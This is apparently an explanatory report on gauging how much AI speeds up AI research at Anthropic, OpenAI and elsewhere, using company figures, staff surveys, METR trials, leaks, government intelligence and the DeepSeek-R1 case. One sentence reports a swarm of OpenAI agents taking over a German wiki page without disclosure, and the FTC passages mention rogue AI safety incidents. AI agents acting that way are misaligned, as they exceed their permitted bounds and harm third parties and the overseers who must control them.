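AI may now let a few experts do what used to take a large research group. If so, small companies founded by senior researchers should become more common and stay small even when they have plenty of money. But a small, well-funded company is weak evidence of this, because investors have offered famous researchers large sums for years and any new company starts small. At least one such company, Reflection AI, has grown to roughly 320 people.

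Departures may also be weak evidence against a large hidden speedup, at least at Anthropic. People who leave lose access to the best internal models, but in 2026 the public got access to models only about two months after staff on average. A researcher who left could soon rent a similar model, and losing the company's chips might matter more to them.

Moves between rival developers are also hard to interpret. In 2025 Stephen McAleer, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that progress in automating AI research was steadily improving even as progress in chatbots was starting to level off. He soon left for Anthropic, according to Transformer. An outsider could take the move as a sign that Anthropic was ahead in automation, but he might equally have preferred its approach to safety.

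Non-compete agreements also delay the evidence. FutureSearch cites non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months as one reason to expect few senior hires at the new companies. A researcher who quits in January may therefore not join a competitor until the following January, when the reason for leaving may be out of date.

### A pattern that would be hard to explain otherwise

A combination of changes over several years would be much better evidence than any of these signals alone. Suppose a developer's research staff falls from 1,000 to 600 over three years, its compute for experiments triples, and its models improve twice as fast as before. Without AI help, by Greenblatt's formula, progress would be only 1.16 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, each remaining researcher would have to do the work of about 3.6 people. Diminishing returns would make the true number higher than 3.6.

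An outsider would first need to rule out other explanations. The developer might have moved work to contractors, bought training data that its own staff used to make, or copied a rival's methods. A company in financial trouble might lose researchers just as an earlier discovery began to produce results. These explanations become less likely if several developers show the same pattern at once, keep paying their remaining researchers well, and continue to hire in sales.

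The compute figure matters as much as the headcount. If compute for experiments had grown tenfold instead of threefold, the same formula would give overall progress 1.75 times as fast with 600 researchers and no AI help, and little would be left to explain. Outsiders would rarely know whether compute had grown threefold or tenfold.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shows this pattern so far. Both planned or carried out rapid hiring in 2026, which is compatible with AI speeding up their research by 20% or by much more.

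## Company statements, staff surveys and leaks

Headcount is consistent with a wide range of speedups, but developers can measure their own use of AI directly, and two of them published figures in 2026. Anthropic gave three in a June essay, *When AI builds itself*, and added a measure of AI-led research in September. OpenAI published its figures on September 6.

| Developer | Figure | Period | What it measures |
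|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of code merged into the main codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic | 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with AI, relative to having none |
| Anthropic | 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI research and development work that Claude leads |
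| OpenAI | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per workday of human labor |
| OpenAI | Over $600 | Mid-August 2026 | Median researcher's daily use of AI, at the prices customers pay |

None of these is a progress speedup, and turning any of them into one takes assumptions that the companies' data can't settle.

### Code that Claude wrote

State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a post that misread the 80% figure as the share of the company's engineers who had switched to agents. The figure is the share of code written by Claude, which was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because ordinary software generated part of the remaining code. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or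 more, counting scripts and experimental code.

AI can write a large share of a team's code without speeding up its work much. Suppose a team writes 100 useful lines a day by hand, and Claude starts adding 400 lines that nobody needs. Claude's share is then 80% and the team produces five times as much code, but its work goes no faster. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

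Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose in 2025, so an eightfold rise from the 2021–2025 baseline would be a larger increase than one from 2024. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Discounting wordy and nearly worthless code brought Kwa's estimate of the labor speedup down to about 1.6.

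### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic's September measure covers much more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty AI research tasks, from choosing projects to reporting results, and rates AI's part in each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective.

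IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level on the scale. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It reached at least the collaboration level on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it autonomously.

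The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have let it lead all of them within a few months. The 15,000 tasks may also include many that staff took on only because Claude made them easy. Such tasks raise Claude's share without relieving people of any work.

Even an accurate figure for the share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't show how much faster staff work. If those tasks once took 26% of staff time and now take none, and nothing else changes, staff work 1.35 times as fast. If they once took 10%, the speedup is 1.11. Faster work on the tasks where Claude only collaborates could make either speedup much larger. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end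 of that year. That forecast depends on a short series of grades, all assigned by Claude.

Anthropic has also tested research judgment, which people still mostly supply. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude to suggest the next step based on the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview's suggestions would be rated better more than half the time overall only if detours made up over two-thirds of all such moments.

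### OpenAI's agents and its "research intern"

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. If four agents work on the same bug and the researcher uses one answer, OpenAI counts the time of all four. A new model that did the same tasks in half the time would lower the figure, even though it would help researchers more.

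The median researcher's $600 a day comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. A tenth of the research organization used more than $7,000 a day, so a fairly small group may account for much of the agents' running time. OpenAI could change the dollar figures by changing its prices. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

Some of OpenAI's other data measure research more directly. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company points out that its compute had also grown a lot. Staff posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these questions, so agents are the most likely explanation. Agents had taken over little of the planning, which still accounted for only a minimal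 fraction of their output.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached a goal from the previous autumn, an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI cites its own measurements but names no test or pass mark that outsiders could use. In its data for the previous six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be useful, but each interruption reduces the time it saves.

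Outsiders can run comparable tests on public models. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a study in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two then-unpublished papers. The agents solved the engineering problems, but the papers' human authors rejected both results, saying the experiments were poorly motivated and the work offered nothing new. The questions were open-ended, so the study doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about well-defined tasks. OpenAI's internal models may also be better than Opus 4.8.

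### How well people judge their own speed

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from asking staff about their own output, which people can badly misjudge. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI cut their time by about 20%, but it made their tasks take 19% longer. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have estimated 80 minutes with it when the true time was 119, an error of almost 1.5 times. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same factor, it would be 2.7-fold instead of fourfold. They had much better tools and another year of practice, so their error could be larger or smaller.

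METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February but called them an unreliable signal.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | Ten from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

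METR thinks the second trial probably underestimated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, though the drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI, and these would have shown a large speedup. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

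A developer that ran such a trial on its own researchers would face the same difficulties, probably in a worse form. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using agents every day, and one Anthropic employee had personally written no code for about five months. People who work this way may no longer remember how long their tasks used to take, and few would agree to do half of them without AI.

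### What the surveys asked

Staff who judge their own speed perfectly could still disagree about what a survey question means. Redwood Research distinguishes between a company whose people work four times as fast and one with four times as many people. Having more people is much less useful, because they can't speed up steps that must be done in order. A researcher who thinks of agents as three extra colleagues might answer "4x" and mean four times as many people. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April that a true fourfold labor speedup would cut the expected wait for AI that can automate coding from 4 years to about 1.3. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey.

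Anthropic said in its June essay that it had asked staff about output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs they took on only because AI made them easy. But "output" could still mean code, experiments or useful findings. Anthropic said many respondents might not have thought carefully about such subtleties, and that it expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than fourfold.

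METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey published in May. Speed meant the difference in how long tasks take, and value meant what the respondent's team or leadership would care about. According to Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarized the results, the median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. Much of the gap could come from tasks that AI does quickly but nobody would have bothered with otherwise. This survey also relies on self-reports, so even the lower figures may be too high.

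In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because of what staff said about the model in a survey. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. It cited the small sample, the coarse answer options, the wording, and its own findings on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

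Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports a survey of 16 people, whose estimates of their productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Because the sample was so small, removing the single 700% answer would lower the mean to 115%. The later poll of 130 people is much less sensitive to one very high answer, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share, such as the one in METR's first trial.

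Readers of the February report could not check the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR advised Anthropic to use a bigger sample and finer answer options, and to report evidence that would show a change earlier. Greenblatt would rather hear from a few employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about them than from a representative sample.

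### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

A company that sells coding agents benefits when people believe that agents have transformed its own work. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about customers spending more as they find more value in its products. Large claims also help a company attract investors and recruit researchers who want to work at the leading company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing for what might be the largest public share sale ever.

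Large figures can also serve a political purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement. Five days later, the company announced that Claude led 26% of its research. Anyone who believes that figure has more reason to support a slowdown.

Companies also have reasons to make small claims or say nothing. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the November assessment to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that reports a dramatic speedup may also invite regulation or have to act under its own safety policy. Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration is a doubling of overall progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that the speedup was still below 2x, but expressed less certainty in a private version of the same report.

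Fear of regulation doesn't explain everything the companies say. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publish their progress toward AI that improves itself. OpenAI and Anthropic also qualified their own figures, which a company interested only in sales would not do. Anthropic said its two largest multiples were probably too high, and OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use.

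It is hard to know which motives are strongest in a given case, but they affect some kinds of figure more than others. Inventing counts of merged code or agent hours would be risky, because an auditor could later check them against company records. A company has more freedom in choosing which counts to publish, and more still in reporting opinions about productivity.

### Leaks and staff testimony

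Leaks sometimes reveal a model before the company is ready to announce it. In late March 2026, journalists learned of Claude Mythos from draft material that Anthropic had accidentally left publicly accessible. Staff had been using an early version for about a month, and the official announcement followed in less than two weeks. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model, and outsiders could later compare the draft's claims with the test results in the system card. The leak showed that a stronger model existed, but outsiders could not tell from it whether AI had sped up the model's development.

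Anonymous sources are harder to check. Anthropic's December chart supported what staff had told Axios about stronger internal models, but claims about productivity are not as simple to test. In April, two months before Anthropic said publicly that its survey result was probably too high, Greenblatt believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the labor speedup closer to 1.5x than 4x. Greenblatt presented this as an impression, without names or a count of people, so readers had to rely on Greenblatt's judgment of what those employees thought.

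Evidence can also get out when agents act outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Outsiders can look at a public website, but they have no comparable way to notice thousands of agents running experiments on a developer's own machines.

In the summer of 2026, employees of the main Western developers signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark counted about 1,337 signatures, and the page for Wiblin's podcast later listed more than 1,350. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development,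 because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

Signatures are easier to verify than anonymous quotes, and the signers included the chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Because such senior people signed, the statement is better evidence of what company leaders believed than of dissent among their staff. It gives no figure for the current speedup and says the future one is hard to predict. The total number of signatures is equal to about a sixth of the roughly 8,000 people OpenAI and Anthropic alone employed by then. Many of those 8,000 don't do research, and nobody has published how many people declined to sign.

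Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have taken such warnings more seriously. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either until its own investigation suggested that progress was about twice as fast as before. The insiders were right that something large was happening, but their fourfold productivity estimate would have been a poor guide to its size. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 came closer. According to Mowshowitz, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR published its estimate.

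## What governments can learn through intelligence and legal powers

Governments can obtain internal records that other outsiders never see, without waiting for a company to publish figures or an employee to leak them. Abroad, their intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into networks. At home, officials can test models by agreement, demand documents and question executives under oath. But officials have mostly used these powers for purposes other than measuring the pace of research.

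### Spying on a research advance

Suppose researchers at a foreign developer discover in March that a new training method cuts the compute they need by a third. They show colleagues a chart of the results, and managers decide to use the method in a training run that starts in May. The company's buildings and power use don't change.

An informant on the team could report the discovery in March, and an intruder in the company's network could copy the chart. An agency that intercepts the managers' messages might learn of the method when the managers plan the May run. Satellite images would not reveal the discovery, and public sources would not reveal it until the company released a model or published a paper.

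| Collection method | What it could reveal about research speed | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Whether a method works, how staff use AI, what managers plan | Work that the source's team doesn't see |
| Intercepted communications | Decisions, dates, complaints about delays | Conversations in person or on well-protected internal systems |
| Imagery | New data centers and their power and cooling | Methods, experiments, how tenants share the chips |
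| Open sources | Released models, papers, job advertisements | Whatever the developer keeps to itself |
| Cyber access | Code, experiment logs, scores of internal models | Systems the intruder can't enter, and decisions nobody wrote down |

A single theft may show how good a model is but not how fast research is moving. To estimate the pace, an agency needs scores from at least two dates. Stolen experiment logs might cover a whole year, but an informant has to stay in the job and keep reporting to cover the same period.

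Some news of research spreads without spying. Rumors, for example, helped prompt OpenAI to attempt the Millennium Prize Problems. China has tried to limit this kind of talk. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress.

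### What Washington asks its agencies to find out

The first major US instructions on AI intelligence were mostly about catching spies. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) gave officials 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would "improve identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats" to American AI. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) described collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the US AI sector as a top priority. An agency could do this well, and learn which American secrets China wants, without learning how fast Chinese developers are improving their own models. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may contain broader instructions.

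The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that agencies prioritize, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the bodies that would assess such projects. CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

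Outsiders can't easily tell how much of either document agencies now follow. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that the memorandum carried out, and told officials to review policies made under that order. The detailed intelligence priorities are secret, so the public can't see whether they changed. The Action Plan is a list of recommendations overseen by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The House Science Committee (2026) listed questions for a January hearing on the plan, including how that office was coordinating the work with other agencies.

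Little is public about what agencies have found either. In their March 2025 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, but a strategy doesn't show how fast research is going. CAISI began publishing tests of Chinese models in September 2025, but these were models anyone could download. It later stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Agencies keep their best findings secret, so the lack of published results doesn't show that they know little.

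### Limits at home

American agencies can't legally spy on OpenAI or Anthropic as they would on a Chinese developer. Under US surveillance law, a company incorporated in the United States is a "US person". To wiretap one for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show a court probable cause that the company is an agent of a foreign power. A criminal wiretap requires probable cause of a crime, and speeding up AI research isn't a crime. A standing executive order also forbids the CIA and other foreign intelligence agencies from collecting intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

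These limits apply even when an intelligence chief is in charge of AI policy. In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The appointment gives Clayton influence over AI companies but no new right to monitor them.

Agencies can still learn indirectly about American developers, including things the developers have not told the government. If the National Security Agency intercepts a foreign spy's report on an American company's training methods, it may read the report, though rules restrict how it keeps and shares information about Americans.

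President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. The requirement lasted a little over a year, until President Trump revoked the order. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the rule would not have covered them.

### Testing by agreement

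In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Biden's memorandum then required the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if companies cooperated. The tests had to cover, among other abilities, whether a model could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. The government was therefore looking at AI that builds AI as a threat, but it didn't ask how much AI was speeding up developers' work.

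A government that tested every important model could plot the scores against the dates when the developer's staff first used each one, and would see a change in the pace of progress before the public did. But testers usually get models that a company plans to release. They may never get a model that the company keeps for its own research, and tests of a finished model don't show how the company made it.

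The public also knows little about how the government now tests models. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework still hadn't been released. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) had also found that many details of the new process were confidential. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the White House announced the accord later in September, the vice president praised the White House's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

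Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, but it depends on foreign companies for access to most frontier models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers so that it could review them first. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems are secure before companies share them with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes another explanation, "Because they're American companies". An ally that relies on voluntary access can therefore lose early access to new models because of a US government decision.

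### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Governments can use subpoenas to legally require companies to hand over documents. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of safety incidents. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each is more than 50 pages long. They cover marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards, and privacy policies.

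On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

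The FTC could learn something about hidden research from the documents. Several of the incidents involved unreleased models, so a full incident file might show when staff were using a model, what they were using it for and what it could do. The marketing files might contain the evidence behind a company's productivity claims.

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. A developer that privately doubles the speed of its research hasn't misled its customers, so investigators would struggle to justify demanding all its experiment logs.

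The FTC has a broader power, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to make companies answer questions about their business even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI investments and partnerships. It could also ask about research automation. Its staff took a year to publish a report on the partnerships, however, and the law bars the commission from publishing trade secrets. The government might learn the pace of a company's research, but the public would get a summary, probably long after the pace had changed again.

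### What other states collect on American developers

American developers are targets too. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. Google didn't discover the copying until around the start of 2024.

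The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of them into a supercomputer. They would help someone build a data center but would show little about how fast Google's researchers were improving its models. The verdict also doesn't prove that a Chinese intelligence agency directed Ding, because economic espionage requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

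A smaller theft from OpenAI may have revealed more about research. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed that the hacker was a private individual and didn't inform the FBI or the public. Employees on such a forum may casually mention which ideas work, which an outsider needs to know to judge the pace of research. The public learned of the breach more than a year after it happened, so governments may have had similar access that nobody has disclosed.

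China's official assessments of American progress are secret, but some Chinese company leaders have given theirs in public. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years below 20%. Lin said that American companies could spend much more compute on next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. This was a judgment about resources, and Lin had a motive to ask for more of them. Chinese outlets such as 机器之心 and IT之家 also report the figures that American companies publish.

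### Judging a secret before it is out of date

An agency that obtains a secret still has to work out whether it matters. The chart of the new training method, for example, might come from a small experiment, and some methods stop helping at full scale. To check, officials would need chips and people who can reproduce the method. Biden's memorandum acknowledged a shortage of AI talent in government. CAISI has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on eight average employees, including stock.

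Chips are expensive too. At $2 per H100-hour, a test that uses 1% of a 10^26-operation training run costs about $700,000, so 14 such tests would use up CAISI's annual budget. Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories have far more money, but they too must compete with AI companies for experts.

The secret also loses value quickly. Cutting compute by a third makes training 1.5 times as efficient, which is about 2.7 months of progress at the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated. If an informant takes a month to pass on the chart and analysts take two more to check it, the developer may already have made an equal gain from other methods. If progress were twice as fast, the same gain would take less than six weeks, so intelligence would go out of date sooner at the time governments most need it.

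Old reports can still help a government measure the pace of a developer's research if they show when the developer made each advance. A government that knows the dates of the last ten advances can tell whether they are coming closer together, even if none of the methods is still in use.

A developer or its government could also plant a false chart to make rivals think it was further ahead, or hide its best results to avoid attention. Direct access to a model makes exaggeration much harder, since analysts can give the model new problems and check its answers. Access is less useful against concealment, because the developer can provide a weaker version. Honest informants can also mislead analysts. Two engineers who heard the same optimistic talk from their manager may look like independent sources.

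### Proposals to learn more

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing center more money and support. The administration has moved to bring it under greater White House influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House, and two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

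Congress could also make access compulsory. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This would reveal far more than voluntary tests do. It would also put copies of the companies' most valuable secrets on government computers, giving foreign spies another place to steal them from. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it has the same gap as Biden's reporting rule.

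The Super Intelligence Force has announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of safety incidents and fix the causes. These reports could alert officials to powerful models that nobody outside the company knew about. But a developer would not have to report a model that doubled the pace of research without causing an incident.

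## How DeepSeek-R1 was misread

Even a developer that hides little can badly surprise outsiders. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. According to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), no company had ever lost so much market value in a day. Fortune (2025) reported that shares also fell more than 19% at the chip company Broadcom and 15% at the manufacturer TSMC. Investors worried that developers might need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

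### What DeepSeek had already published

Most of what surprised them had been public for weeks or months.

| Date | Release | What outsiders could learn | Time before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | The main design that later made R1 cheap to run | About 8 months |
| November 20, 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek had a reasoning model close to OpenAI's first | 68 days |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | The model R1 is built on, with its methods and training cost | 32 days |
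| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A finished reasoning model, free to download | 7 days |

DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction at about 93% and reports that the method had caught the attention of many leading American developers. SemiAnalysis had already been writing about DeepSeek for months when it published the analysis.

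DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview with the claim that the model matched OpenAI's o1-preview, then about two months old, on two sets of mathematics problems. Anyone could try the model on DeepSeek's website. The news site The Decoder covered it under the headline *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) then mentioned that DeepSeek had used a model from its "DeepSeek-R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning. A careful reader therefore knew 25 days before R1's release that DeepSeek already had a stronger reasoning model.

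Some of what was reported in January was new. R1 matched the full version of o1, and S&P Global compared R1's price of $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of text) with o1's $60. But Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to a more efficient model. Google had also released a reasoning model a month earlier that got little attention, though it was cheaper than R1 and did better on the three benchmarks Google reported.

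Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month earlier. He suspected that R1 drew so much interest because it showed users its reasoning. R1-Lite-Preview had done the same in November without causing a crash, so this can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek had since launched a phone app, which reached the top of Apple's App Store and put the model in front of people who don't read technical reports.

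DeepSeek's releases showed at least eight months of steady work, although the headlines made its progress look like a sudden leap in January. Analysts at S&P Global similarly rejected the idea of a "sudden rebalancing" in AI leadership because it ignored longer progress by Chinese developers.

### The price of a training run

People who did read the V3 report often made a different mistake. DeepSeek had listed the chip-hours for V3's final training and priced them at an assumed $2 an hour. It published the same kinds of figures for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

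| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The three V3 stages add up to 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million. DeepSeek wrote next to these figures that they excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many readers still took them for the cost of developing the model, and some applied them to R1. According to TechSpot, Nvidia lost $600 billion in value because of the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of big companies' resources. DeepSeek had disclosed a month earlier that the figure omitted research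 costs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called it "misleading" for that reason the day after the crash.

Other people doubted that the figure was true even for the final run. Epoch AI checked it with a standard approximation, in which pretraining takes six operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

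6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had to run at only about 23% of their peak speed to do this in the reported 55 days. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for such a design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used another formula and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's total. The reported number was sound, but it measured something narrower than what most readers wanted to know.

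The misreading came back in September. The new R1 figures add up to $294,000, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model. But ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented $294,000 as the cost "all told". A Reuters story carried by CTV News compared that figure, which covers only the last 5% of DeepSeek's training bill, with OpenAI's whole bill, citing Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million.

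### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek has not published the cost of its research, so outsiders had to estimate it from the company's chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many H20s on order. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost $944 million. Nvidia designed the H800 and then the less powerful H20 to comply with successive American export rules.

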